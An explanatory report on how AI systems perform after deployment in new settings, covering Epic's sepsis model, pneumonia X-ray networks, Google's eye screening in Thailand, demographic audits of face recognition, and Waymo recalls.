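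Hundreds of hospitals were using the model by 2021. That year, Andrew Wong, Karandeep Singh and colleagues published an external validation of it at the University of Michigan's hospitals, which had not supplied training data. They examined 38,455 stays by 27,697 adults in 2018 and 2019. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 stays, or 7%.

The model's AUROC was 0.63. At the hospital's alert threshold, a score of 6, it flagged 6,971 stays, or 18% of the total. It caught 843 of the 2,552 sepsis cases, a sensitivity of 33%. Only 12% of its alerts were correct, so doctors had to evaluate about eight flagged patients to find one with sepsis. Flagging the same number of stays at random would have caught 18% of the cases, and 7% of the alerts would have been correct.

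### Why the score fell

Several things differed between Epic's tests and Michigan's, and the fall in AUROC alone doesn't show which of them mattered.

A difference in prevalence can't directly lower the AUROC, which measures how often the model gives a patient with sepsis a higher risk score than a patient without it. Prevalence does affect the share of alerts that are correct. If sepsis had been twice as common in Michigan and nothing else had differed, about 23% of alerts would have been correct instead of 12%.

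University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes a comparison of the Epic sepsis model's performance at nine hospitals, covering more than 800,000 patient encounters. The model did worse at hospitals where sepsis, cancer and multiple health conditions were more common, possibly because very sick patients without sepsis are hard to tell apart from those with it. These features tend to occur together, so nine hospitals are too few to separate their effects.

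A model's performance can also vary between departments within a single health system, so even another department of the same hospital can be a new setting. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, tested a later version of Epic's model at nine hospitals in and around Boston. Its AUROC for sepsis within eight hours was 0.90 in emergency departments, 0.82 on wards and 0.76 in intensive care.

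Epic and the Michigan team also defined sepsis differently. Epic had identified cases from billing codes and dated their onset from the moment a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used clinical criteria closer to those of US health agencies. Singh said Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but that its definition was imprecise and not the one that matters to patients. This difference resembles concept shift, because the correct answer for the same patient record can differ between hospitals.

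Dutta and colleagues compared the same set of model scores for 198,494 hospital visits with three established definitions of sepsis. The AUROC was 0.85, 0.89 or 0.94 depending on the definition. That range of 0.09 is a large fraction of the gap between Epic's figures and Michigan's, which was 0.13 to 0.20. The range comes from a different version of the model, so it can't be subtracted from the gap, but it suggests that the choice of definition could plausibly explain part of the gap. Cohen, Foster and colleagues (2024) found in *Subtle variation in sepsis-III definitions markedly influences predictive performance within and across* that even small variations within one of these definitions can markedly change measured performance.

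The remaining possible explanation is that the model's inputs reflected what clinicians had already done. Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) tested this on 77,582 Michigan hospital stays in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*. They kept the hospital, the model and the definition of sepsis the same, and changed only which scores they included in the evaluation.

| Scores counted | AUROC | Sensitivity | Correct alerts |
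|---|---|---|---|
| All scores until discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only before clinicians had also ordered a related test or treatment | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

In 85% of the stays with sepsis, clinicians had ordered antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test before the patient met the formal criteria. Antibiotics were also among the model's inputs, so the model could raise its score partly because a doctor had already acted, and the doctor then learned little from the alert. University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection may be cribbing doctors’* (2024) reports that Jenna Wiens, who led the research, suspects that some of the health data reflect clinicians' suspicion of sepsis.

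Early prediction is also harder because the record contains less information. To estimate this effect, Kamran and colleagues built a simple comparison model from vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, but not clinicians' orders. Its AUROC fell from 0.60 to 0.51 when they excluded predictions made after the first order, while the AUROC of Epic's model fell from 0.62 to 0.47. If the comparison model is a fair guide, more than half of the fall in Epic's AUROC came from having to predict earlier, and the rest from reliance on clinicians' actions.

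Testing the model at a new hospital would not have been enough to expose this shortcut, because doctors almost everywhere order blood cultures when they suspect sepsis. When all scores were counted, the model's AUROC in Michigan was 0.87, higher than Epic's own figures. The researchers found the problem by asking when a prediction would still have been useful.

The share of alerts that are correct also depends on timing. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model in 2 county emergency departments* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) covers 145,885 visits to two emergency departments in Houston. If an alert counted as correct only when sepsis followed within six hours, 7.6% of alerts were correct. If sepsis at any time in the hospital stay counted, 31.4% were correct, but in half of those cases the alert came after sepsis had begun.

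Ostermayer and colleagues think racial differences between their patients, who were mostly Hispanic or Black, and the people in Epic's data probably contributed to the poor results. They did not report the model's accuracy by race, so their study doesn't test that explanation.

### Epic's reply and the effect on patients

In a statement quoted in TechTarget's *Data Questions Sepsis Prediction Models, Predictive Analytics*, Epic objected that the 2021 study had used a low threshold, which produces more false alarms, and had left out the tuning that hospitals should do before they turn the model on. The company also said that the model would probably have identified 183 patients in the study whom clinicians might otherwise have missed, and that customers could see the model's full formula.

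The threshold was within the range Epic recommended. A higher one would have reduced false alarms, but it would also have missed more than the 67% of sepsis cases already missed, and it could not have changed the AUROC, which covers all thresholds. The first version's weights were fixed, which also limited tuning. A better argument for the model is that it flagged 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics promptly. To find them, however, doctors would have had to review 6,971 flagged stays, or 38 for each of these patients.

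Epic also cited favourable research. MedCity News (2021) mentions a University of Colorado Health study in which the model was more accurate than the hospital system's existing warning score, so even a poor model can still improve on what a hospital already has.

These accuracy figures don't measure whether patients were better or worse off. In a randomised trial at MetroHealth, a hospital system in Cleveland, emergency patients received antibiotics sooner and spent more days alive and out of hospital when staff saw the model's alerts. Dutta and colleagues also discuss a before-and-after study by Cull and colleagues, in which the odds of dying of sepsis in hospital fell by 44% after the alerts began. That result is less convincing because the study relied on billing codes. Staff who are looking harder for sepsis will record more mild cases, which lowers the death rate even if treatment doesn't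 improve.

The trial doesn't contradict the Michigan results, because external validation of a model's scores doesn't measure how its alerts affect care. An alert can help by prompting staff to treat a patient sooner, even if they already suspected sepsis. It can also do harm by leading to unnecessary antibiotics or getting staff used to ignoring alarms.

### The second version

Epic released a new version of its sepsis model in 2022. It combines many small decision trees instead of adding up weighted facts, and hospitals can retrain it on their own records. Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm* quotes the company as saying it had also adopted Sepsis-3, an international definition based on suspected infection and organ dysfunction.

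In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested the model on 227,091 hospital visits in four US health systems. For each system, they found the threshold at which the model caught 60% of sepsis cases.

| Health system | AUROC | Threshold | Correct alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 13% |
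| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 29 | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare, Atlanta | 0.90 | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth, Cleveland | 0.92 | 35 | 20% |

The new version did better at every site than the old one, whose AUROC on the same visits ranged from 0.65 to 0.84. When the test used only scores from before clinicians had recognised sepsis, the new version's AUROC fell only slightly, to between 0.80 and 0.90, so it seems to depend much less on clinicians' actions than the old one did. But the thresholds varied so much between hospitals that one could not safely copy another's. At Michigan, Emory's threshold of 37 would have caught fewer than 60% of cases, probably far fewer.

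The results also exclude some difficult patients. Epic advises against using scores from the first hour if the patient has no blood count yet, and Wong and colleagues left out patients who developed sepsis in that period. These patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases at Michigan. Sepsis-3 can also miss cases, because a patient counts as having a suspected infection only if clinicians order both a culture and antibiotics. If the model correctly flagged a patient whom clinicians never treated, the study would record a false alarm.

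All four health systems had retrained the model on their own past patients before the test. The study therefore shows how well a retrained model works on later patients, which buyers of a retrained model need to know, but not how well the original model works at a new health system.

In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) tested the model on 31,951 stays at three other Boston-area hospitals without training it on data from those hospitals. Its AUROC was 0.86, within the range of the retrained versions. The calculation used only the highest score from each stay, taken from the eight hours before onset for patients who developed sepsis and from the whole stay for everyone else. It therefore excluded earlier false alarms in patients who later developed sepsis. The short stays of patients without sepsis,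 typically about five hours, also raised the AUROC because they left little time for a false alarm.

Staff receive alerts one at a time, so Tuttle and colleagues also scored the predictions hour by hour. This gave an AUROC of 0.62, and the share of alerts that were correct fell from 14.5% to 4%, which is about 24 false alerts for each true one. Wong and colleagues had found AUROCs of 0.75 to 0.85 when they scored individual predictions over 12 hours. Local training may explain some of the difference, but the two teams also averaged their results differently.

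Epic reported that 95 healthcare organisations with 731 hospitals were using the new version by August 2025, and that more than 100 organisations were still using the original.

### Pneumonia models that recognised the hospital

The sepsis studies could only partly separate the causes of a drop in performance. An earlier study of chest X-rays separated them better because its researchers could deliberately change one suspected cause. *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia in chest radiographs* (2018), by John Zech and colleagues, is the research behind the pneumonia detector that Geirhos and colleagues used as an example of a shortcut. The study used about 158,000 X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of hospitals in Indiana. In three of five comparisons, networks did significantly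 worse on X-rays from outside hospitals than on held-out X-rays from the hospitals they had trained on.

A network trained on both NIH and Mount Sinai images had an AUROC of 0.931 on new images from those two sources and 0.815 on images from Indiana. The Indiana figure is imprecise (confidence interval 0.745 to 0.885) because only about 1% of those images showed pneumonia, but the gap is still too large to attribute to chance.

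The researchers also trained a network to identify the source of an X-ray, and it was correct for more than 99.9% of the NIH and Mount Sinai images. Knowing the source helped predict pneumonia, because about 34% of the Mount Sinai images showed pneumonia, compared with about 1% of the NIH images. In the combined test set, a rule that ranked every Mount Sinai image as more likely to show pneumonia than every NIH image had an AUROC of 0.861 without using any information about the patient's lungs.

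The ability to recognise a hospital doesn't prove that the pneumonia network used the hospital to make its predictions, so Zech and colleagues drew new training sets in which they controlled how common pneumonia was at each of the two hospitals that supplied the data. When pneumonia was equally common at both, the network did about as well in Indiana as at those two hospitals. When it was ten times as common at one of them, the network's score at the two hospitals rose, but its score in Indiana did not. This is good evidence that the difference in prevalence led the network to use the hospital as a clue.

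Adding a second hospital's data can make a held-out score more misleading if disease rates at the two hospitals differ. A developer who pools data from several sources should check the AUROC within each source, where knowing the hospital doesn't help rank patients, and keep at least one source out of training altogether.

### Google's eye screening in Thai clinics

A system can also fail in a new setting by giving no answer. Google had developed a network to detect diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina that can cause blindness. In earlier tests, it had done about as well as specialists. *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics for the Detection of Diabetic Retinopathy*, by Emma Beede and colleagues, describes its use at 11 clinics in Thailand in 2018 and 2019. Nurses there had been photographing patients' eyes and sending the pictures to specialists,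 who could take weeks to reply. The network was supposed to produce a result within minutes.

In the first six months, the system rejected 393 of 1,838 photographs, or 21%, as too poor to grade. Most clinics had no room that nurses could darken properly, so patients' pupils stayed small and the pictures came out dim. The system was intended for use in these clinics, so such photographs were ordinary inputs there, though they would have been unusual in a carefully collected dataset. Slow internet connections also caused delays because each photograph had to be uploaded.

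Refusing a bad photograph is safer than guessing, but it can burden patients. Those whose photographs were rejected were told to see a specialist elsewhere, sometimes when the nurse could see nothing wrong in the picture. This could mean a long journey and a day off work. An accuracy score that leaves out rejected photographs also exaggerates how useful the system is. If a system is right on 95% of the pictures it grades and rejects 21%, it gives a correct answer for only 75% of all pictures.

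Beede and colleagues studied how the system fitted into the clinics' work and did not measure its diagnostic accuracy or what happened to patients' sight. Because of their findings, specialists began to review rejected photographs together with the patients' records, so a rejection no longer led automatically to a referral.

After this poor start, the system did well in a larger Thai study that Paisan Ruamviboonsuk and colleagues published in 2022. It screened 7,651 patients at nine primary care sites and detected 91.4% of sight-threatening cases, compared with 84.8% for the specialists who reviewed the photographs. Its specificity was about the same as theirs. In 2024 Google licensed the model to partners in Thailand and India.

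### What makers of authorised devices report

Buyers can rarely find comparable evidence in a medical AI device's public documents. In 2021 Eric Wu and colleagues reviewed the summaries of 130 devices that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had authorised between 2015 and 2020. For 93 of them, the summary did not report an evaluation at more than one site. Almost all the studies were retrospective, meaning the makers tested the device on existing records instead of following new patients.

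Later surveys covered more devices and found similar gaps. Vijaytha Muralidharan and colleagues examined 692 authorisations up to 2023 in *A scoping review of reporting gaps in FDA-approved AI medical devices*. Only 3.6% reported the race or ethnicity of study participants, and 81.6% did not report their ages. In a 2025 survey of 903 devices, Daniel Windecker and colleagues found a clinical performance study for 56%. Of those studies, 29% gave results by sex and 23% by age group.

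These surveys count only what the public summaries contain, and a company may have tested its device at several hospitals but given the details to the regulator alone. Without those details, a hospital can't check whether the test patients resembled its own. For sepsis models, Wong and colleagues advise hospitals to do their own validation before relying on the alerts.

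## Audits of face recognition by demographic group

Results by sex or age are much easier to find for face recognition than for medical AI devices, whose makers seldom publish them. NIST has measured differences between demographic groups since 2017, and Britain's National Physical Laboratory has tested the algorithm that UK police use.

### How an audit works

A face recognition algorithm converts each photograph into a list of numbers and compares two lists to produce a similarity score. If the score reaches a threshold $T$, the system treats the photographs as showing the same person. An auditor needs photographs labelled with each person's identity and group, and calculates two error rates for each group $g$:

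$$\mathrm{FNMR}_g(T)=\frac{\text{same-person pairs scoring below }T}{\text{all same-person pairs}}$$

$$\mathrm{FMR}_g(T)=\frac{\text{different-person pairs scoring }T\text{ or more}}{\text{all different-person pairs}}$$

Audits of face recognition measure the false non-match rate and the false match rate for each demographic group. A single figure such as worst-group accuracy would combine the two, although these errors harm different people. A false non-match may lock a traveller out of a passport gate, while a false match may let an impostor through or make an innocent person a suspect. The test set needs to cover every group but doesn't need to match the population's proportions.

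An audit should use the same threshold for every group, because nearly all real systems do. Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2019), in *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3*, criticise academic studies that compare groups' false non-match rates at equal false match rates. This in effect gives each group its own threshold and hides any difference in false match rates.

The auditor must also decide which strangers to compare. Random pairs often differ in sex, age or ancestry, which makes them easy to tell apart. For one algorithm, Grother and colleagues found that pairing people of the same sex, age group and country of birth raised the false match rate more than tenfold in every country. An impostor would probably choose a stolen passport from someone who looks similar, so the higher rate is more realistic.

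### From Gender Shades to NIST's 2019 evaluation

Buolamwini and Gebru's *Gender Shades* (2018) made audits of this kind widely known. It tested three commercial programs that guess a person's sex from a photograph, using pictures of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries, chosen to give a good balance of sexes and skin types. The highest error rate was 34.7% for darker-skinned women and 0.8% for lighter-skinned men.

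The programs behind these figures sorted single faces into two classes and never compared two photographs, so the figures are not error rates for face recognition, though people often cite them that way. Grother and colleagues looked for similar differences in face recognition itself. They ran 189 mostly commercial algorithms from 99 developers on 18.27 million images of 8.49 million people. The images were US police mugshots, visa photographs, portraits from applications for immigration benefits, and pictures taken at border crossings.

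False match rates often differed between groups by a factor of 10 to more than 100. In the application portraits, they were highest for people born in West Africa, East Africa and East Asia, and lowest for those born in Eastern Europe. Women's rates were typically two to five times men's, and rates were also higher for children and the elderly. In the mugshots, American Indians had the highest rates.

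False non-match rates usually differed between groups by a factor of less than three, and the ranking of the groups depended on the photographs. Black people had the lowest rates in mugshots, while people born in Africa and the Caribbean generally had the highest rates in the lower-quality border photographs.

### Error rates since 2019

Biometric Update's *NIST seeks feedback on measurement of biometric bias* reported in 2022 that differences between groups had narrowed, though it was hard to measure by how much. The differences remain large for some algorithms. Grother's June 2026 presentation, *Face Recognition*, gives results for a 2023 Innovatrics algorithm at one fixed threshold. The false match rate was about 1 in 16,000 for Polish men aged 20 to 35, 1 in 200 for Kenyan women aged 20 or under, and 1 in 72 for Nigerian women over 65.

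Large ratios between groups' error rates can go with small absolute differences. The Bipartisan Policy Center's *Face Recognition Technology Accuracy and Performance* notes that the worst group's false positive rate is often more than 100 times the best group's, while absolute differences in performance are often below one percentage point. A difference that small may hardly matter to someone unlocking a phone, but it matters much more in a database search, which compares one photograph with thousands or millions of others and so has many chances to produce a false match.

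### The UK police search algorithm

UK police use an algorithm from the company Cognitec to search custody photographs in the Police National Database. The Home Office commissioned a test of the algorithm and published the results on 4 December 2025. The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) describes the test, which used photographs of 401 volunteers and a database of about 180,000 images. Nearly all the database images were custody photographs, with about 30,000 from each sex in each of three ethnic groups: Asian, Black and White.

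The auditors searched for each volunteer twice, once with a photograph of that person in the database and once without. A search without the photograph counted as a false positive if it returned anyone at or above the threshold.

| Threshold | Correct person found, all groups | False positives, White | False positives, Asian | False positives, Black | False positives, Black women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
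| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0% | 0.2% | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 0.04% | 4.0% | 5.5% | 9.9% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 11.6% | 43.7% | 51.0% | 71.6% |

At a threshold of 0.80, the false positive rate for Black volunteers is about 140 times the rate for White volunteers. Lowering the threshold to 0.70 reduces that ratio to about four but increases the absolute difference from 5 percentage points to 39. The ratio at 0.80 is very imprecise because the White rate has a standard error as large as the rate itself, though the difference is too large to be chance.

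A threshold of 0.90 removed the false positives, but the rate of missed matches then differed by group. The algorithm found 97.9% of Asian volunteers, 91.3% of White volunteers and 86.9% of Black volunteers. With no threshold, it ranked the right person first in 3,510 of 3,513 searches, so accuracy was almost identical across groups. But without a threshold, a search for someone who isn't in the database returns a list of only the wrong people.

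### From error rates to errors in use

In a police search, a false positive mainly affects the person whose stored photograph comes up, not the unknown person in the search image. How many people of each group this happens to depends on more than the algorithm. Grother expresses the expected number of false matches as

$$N=p^{\mathsf T}Fg,$$

where $p$ lists how many searches involve each group, $g$ lists how many people from each group are in the database, and $F$ is a table of false match rates for every pairing of groups. Suppose a database holds 20,000 people from group A and 80,000 from group B. The false match rate is 1 in 100,000 within group A, 1 in 10 million within group B, and zero between them. A thousand searches for people from each group would then produce about 200 false matches in group A and 8 in group B. If only 2,000 people from group A were in the database, the 200 would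 fall to 20 with the same algorithm.

The National Physical Laboratory similarly reweighted its searches to match arrests in England and Wales. In the arrest figures it used, Black women account for about 1% of arrests and White men for 69%. When every group was searched equally often at a threshold of 0.70, Black women made up 37% of the wrong people the algorithm ranked first, and White men 4%. After reweighting, the shares were 9% and 29%. Black women were still heavily overrepresented relative to arrests, but most of the wrong candidates came from other groups.

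Even the adjusted figures are not an estimate of errors in police work. The researchers reweighted the searches but left the database balanced, and the real police database probably isn't. Their photographs were generally good, while police may have only a distant or blurred image. Grother shows that a picture of 32 by 24 pixels can score highly against a stranger's face, and recommends keeping such anomalous inputs out of the algorithm. Officers check the candidates before acting on them, but the laboratory did not test how often they catch a mistake. The Association of Police and Crime Commissioners, quoted by DIGIT, said there was no evidence of harm in any individual case so far, but that this was "more by luck than design".

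The choice of threshold has been contentious because investigators want leads. Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that forces successfully lobbied to keep using a system known to be biased after complaining that a more accurate version produced fewer potential suspects. A stricter threshold is unwelcome because the search misses more people. In the laboratory's figures, raising the threshold from 0.80 to 0.90 increases the share missed from 1% to 8%.

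The ICO, the data protection regulator, was not told of the problem until late November 2025, despite regular contact with the Home Office and police, according to its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025). A Home Office minister told Parliament on 15 December that the government had already acted on the findings, as Parallel Parliament's *Police* (2025) records. The Home Office has also had the laboratory test an algorithm from another company, Idemia, and intends to use it in a new national face-matching service.

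### Algorithms developed in East Asia

These audits measure how error rates differ between demographic groups, but they don't explain why. The best clue in NIST's data is that several algorithms developed in China did not have raised false match rates on East Asian faces. Grother and colleagues give detailed results for one of these, from the company Yitu, and for a reference algorithm with the more common pattern. The table shows some of these results, converted to false matches per 100,000 comparisons between men aged 35 to 50 from the same country.

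| Country of birth | Reference algorithm | Yitu |
|---|---|---|
| Poland | 3.4 | 3.2 |
| China | 102 | 3.0 |
| Japan | 89 | 14 |
| Philippines | 129 | 30 |
| Nigeria | 47 | 11 |

Yitu had said in 2017 that its training data included around a billion photographs of Chinese nationals. Its algorithm told Chinese men apart as well as it did Polish men, but it made four times as many false matches for Japanese men and nine times as many for Filipino men. One would expect this pattern if performance depended on which faces were in the training data. The result for Chinese men also shows that high false match rates on Chinese faces are not inevitable.

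*An Other-Race Effect for Face Recognition Algorithms* provides earlier evidence of the same kind. It compares a combination of eight Western algorithms with a combination of five East Asian ones. At the low false match rates that security systems need, each combination was more accurate on faces from its own region.

However, a developer's location is only a rough proxy for its training data. Other Chinese developers, including SenseTime and DeepGlint, had raised rates across East Asia, and two developers that NIST understood to be based in India and Bangladesh had no advantage on South Asian faces. Yitu's algorithm also did much better than the reference algorithm on Nigerian men, which a large collection of Chinese photographs doesn't obviously explain. Companies also differ in their network designs and training methods, and NIST tested finished algorithms without retraining them. The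 comparison makes training data a likely cause of the gap on East Asian faces but can't show how much of it the data explain.

### Whether balanced training data remove the gap

NIST's *FRTE Demographics*, the page for its continuing evaluation, lists underrepresentation in training data as one possible cause of raised false match rates. This does not establish that a training set with equal numbers from each group would produce equal error rates. Researchers have tested that more directly by training networks on different mixtures of faces.

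In *How Does Gender Balance In Training Data Affect Face Recognition Accuracy?* (2020), Albiero and colleagues trained networks on seven mixtures of men and women. Training on equal numbers did not produce equal accuracy for men and women, and another mixture produced a smaller gap. Gwilliam and colleagues found something similar for race in *Rethinking Common Assumptions to Mitigate Racial Bias in Face Recognition Datasets* (2021), where training only on African faces led to less bias than training on a balanced set. Some groups may need more examples than others before a network can tell their members apart equally well. Both studies used research networks, but their results are strong evidence that equal numbers are not a general remedy for accuracy gaps between groups.

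Balanced training data may not be necessary either. Grother and colleagues could detect no difference in false positives between groups in the database-search algorithms that some developers submitted to NIST. One of these developers was Idemia, which had publicly described its approach. Grother and colleagues suggest that developers who lack diverse data could change the cost function, the formula that training minimises, to penalise differences between groups.

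Training data also can't correct a bad photograph. Underexposure can remove detail from dark-skinned faces and overexposure from light-skinned ones, and a camera at the wrong height can distort the faces of very tall or short people. These problems mainly cause false non-matches, and they may explain why Black people had the lowest false non-match rates in standardised mugshots while people born in Africa and the Caribbean had high rates in border pictures. Better lighting and cameras would probably reduce these errors more than new training data would. They would help less with false matches, which differ between groups even in excellent portraits.

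An operator who cannot retrain an algorithm can still raise its threshold until the worst-affected group has an acceptable false match rate, but this causes more false non-matches for everyone. Setting a separate threshold for each group would avoid some of these errors, but Grother and colleagues reject the idea for identity checks. If a passport gate applied a lower threshold to some nationalities, stolen passports from those countries would become more valuable to impostors.

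## Incident records from driverless taxis

Incident records from driverless taxis start with failures, unlike audits of face recognition, where auditors choose which photographs to compare and so know how many trials lie behind each error rate. After a crash, a video or a traffic citation brings a case to light, investigators try to work out what the car did. In the United States, two federal agencies do much of this work. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) regulates vehicle safety and oversees recalls, and the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates accidents and recommends changes. Most of the recent records concern Waymo, the driverless taxi company of Google's parent, Alphabet.

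A driverless taxi may mishandle an unusual situation because its training data lacked similar cases, two of its rules conflicted, a software update broke behaviour that used to be correct, or a person who was supposed to catch the error missed it. These failures can look identical to a bystander, and more representative data would not fix all of them.

### The Tempe crash

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car was driving itself, with a safety driver at the wheel, when it struck and killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona. She was pushing a bicycle across a road, away from any crosswalk. The NTSB's 2019 report found that the sensors had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the software never classified her as a pedestrian. It switched between "vehicle", "bicycle" and "other", discarding the record of her earlier movement with each switch, so it could not predict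 that she would cross the car's path.

The NTSB also found that the system's design did not allow for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk, even though people cross this way every day. More training images of people pushing bicycles might have made the system's labels more consistent, but they would not have corrected that omission.

In the Tempe crash, the software detected that a collision was imminent 1.2 seconds before it happened. Uber had programmed a one-second delay before emergency action, to stop the car from braking hard at false alarms, and relied on the safety driver to step in, but the driver was looking at a phone. The NTSB named the driver's inattention as the probable cause and listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment and poor oversight of its drivers among the contributing factors.

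### School buses in Atlanta and Austin

US states require drivers to stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights or has extended its stop arm, a hinged stop sign on the side of the bus. In September 2025, a Waymo car in Atlanta stopped for such a bus and then drove around it, close to children getting off. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) records that the agency opened an investigation on 17 October. Waymo's system had passed 100 million miles that July and was adding about two million a week, so NHTSA thought it very likely that similar incidents had already happened.

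Austin's school district had several videos of Waymo cars illegally passing its buses. It had put cameras on all 519 buses in 2024, according to School Transportation News, but only searched the footage for Waymo cars after the Atlanta case. Its bus drivers had not reported any violations, a district police officer told reporters in FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times*. By 24 November the district had documented 19, the number NHTSA's Tanya Topka cited that day in an email to Waymo, *School Bus Follow Up Austin* (2025). In one case, according to The Robot Report, a student had just crossed in front of the car and was still in the road when it passed the bus.

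In *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), filed with NHTSA on 10 December for 3,067 vehicles, Waymo explained why its cars sometimes drove on while a school bus still had its lights flashing or its stop arm out. The cars follow a rule against obstructing priority vehicles, which include school buses. The rule had not caused this problem until a software release dated 20 August, which reached most of the fleet in mid-September, changed how the cars predicted what other road users intended to do. With the new predictions, a car yielding to a bus sometimes calculated that it was in the way of that bus or another priority vehicle, and drove on to clear the path.

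On this account, a software change exposed a conflict between two rules, one to stay stopped and one to keep out of the way. The car had already begun to yield to the bus, so a shortage of school buses in the training data isn't an obvious explanation. The new prediction method may have learned from too few examples of cars waiting beside buses, but the filing doesn't describe its training, so a data gap can be neither confirmed nor ruled out.

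Waymo's engineers identified the fault in October while investigating a rise in such events. Between 5 and 17 November, the company installed new software that no longer prioritized clearing the way over staying stopped. It told NHTSA that it knew of 12 citations and no collisions linked to the fault. The district's separate count of 19 violations includes every illegal pass its cameras recorded, whatever the cause.

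Phil Koopman, who has worked on autonomous vehicle safety for about 30 years, argues in *The Waymo School Bus Problem* that this explanation does not match the videos. In many of them, the car never visibly stops or slows down. FOX 7 Austin also describes recordings of cars that kept accelerating past buses while students were getting on and off. The recall report covers only cars that were stopped or stopping, so it probably leaves out at least one other fault.

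Waymo later held a data-collection session with the district to record buses' light patterns under various conditions. In a statement that Koopman quotes, the company said it was "reviewing these learnings". The session is weak evidence that missing data caused the earlier failures. It suggests that Waymo thought its cars might need more examples of bus signals, but a company under investigation has good reason to collect such data whatever it believes the cause is.

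### Incidents after the fix

Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that Waymo said it believed the update had made its cars better than human drivers around school buses. The district disagreed, since five of its 19 incidents had happened after Waymo assured it that new software would solve the problem. Those five don't prove much about the update, because Waymo installed it in stages and some of the cars may not have had it yet. The staged installation can't explain later incidents.

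*Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary NTSB account, describes an incident in Austin on the morning of 12 January 2026, in clear weather. An empty Waymo car was driving towards a school bus that had stopped on the other side of the street to pick up students. The car was the first vehicle to stop. It then sent a remote assistance worker in Novi, Michigan, the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The worker answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms.

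In this case the human fallback failed. The car had waited and requested help, as a designer would want from a system that cannot reliably interpret a scene. The November update could not have prevented the error, because it changed how the car weighed its rules, not how remote workers answered questions. The car may have sent the prompt because its software could not identify the signals reliably, or the prompt may have been a routine request for confirmation. The NTSB has not yet explained why the worker gave the wrong answer or what the worker could see.

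Five human drivers passed the same bus, four of them before the Waymo car moved, so "better than human drivers" is a lower standard at a school bus than it may sound. Their behaviour doesn't excuse the car's.

On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, an investigation of whether a recall has solved the problem, covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles. According to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026), which quotes the agency's filing, "a majority" of the incidents in the earlier investigation happened after 17 November 2025, when Waymo finished installing the update. A Reuters story in Claims Journal, *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026), reports that the agency will look for the causes of those later incidents.

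The update therefore did not end the problem, even though Waymo says it had validated the software before release. It may still have made incidents less frequent. The faulty release had been in wide use for only about nine weeks when the update was completed, and much more time has passed since then. If there were 20 incidents in those nine weeks and 30 in the next 30 school weeks, for example, most would have come after the update, but the weekly rate would have fallen from about 2.2 to 1. Bot Mutiny notes that the total number of incidents is not public, so outsiders cannot calculate the actual rates.

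*La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions liées* (St-Pierre, 2026) reports that Waymo says it has had no school-bus citations since March 2026. That is encouraging, but the period includes the summer holidays, when few school buses run, and a violation leads to a citation only if a camera or police officer records it.

### Floods, closed lanes and hand signals

Waymo filed at least four more recalls in 2026. All four concern situations that any city driver meets sooner or later, but rarely.

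| Filed | Vehicles | What the cars did | What Waymo disclosed about the cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| May | 3,791 | Slowed down but did not stop for flooded lanes on faster roads | The car had detected the water |
| July | 3,871 | Drove at speed in freeway construction zones | Wrong priority among hazards, failure to recognise the zone, or both |
| November | 4,488 | Entered closed freeway lanes and kept driving | "Unusual circumstances", with no final remedy yet |
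| November | 4,488 | Did not respond correctly to hand signals at a junction | Something briefly blocked the car's view of the officer |

The flood recall followed a single event on 20 April, when an empty car came to an impassable flooded stretch of a road with a 40 mph limit. The car detected the water, slowed down and drove on, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). Because the car had recognized the water, more pictures of floods would not have solved the problem unless they also changed its response. As an interim remedy, Waymo kept its cars away from faster roads at times and places with a high risk of flooding. This narrowed the cars' operational design domain, the conditions in which a company intends its automated vehicles to operate.

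NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) describes Waymo cars driving into construction zones. In six events in Phoenix on 11 and 19 April, cars did not recognise ramp closure signs and drove past them into planned roadworks. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between traffic cones into lanes where construction was under way. Waymo attributes the Bay Area events to the cars giving too much weight to other freeway hazards "and/or" failing to recognise the construction zone, so the filing does not establish whether one or both of these caused the events.

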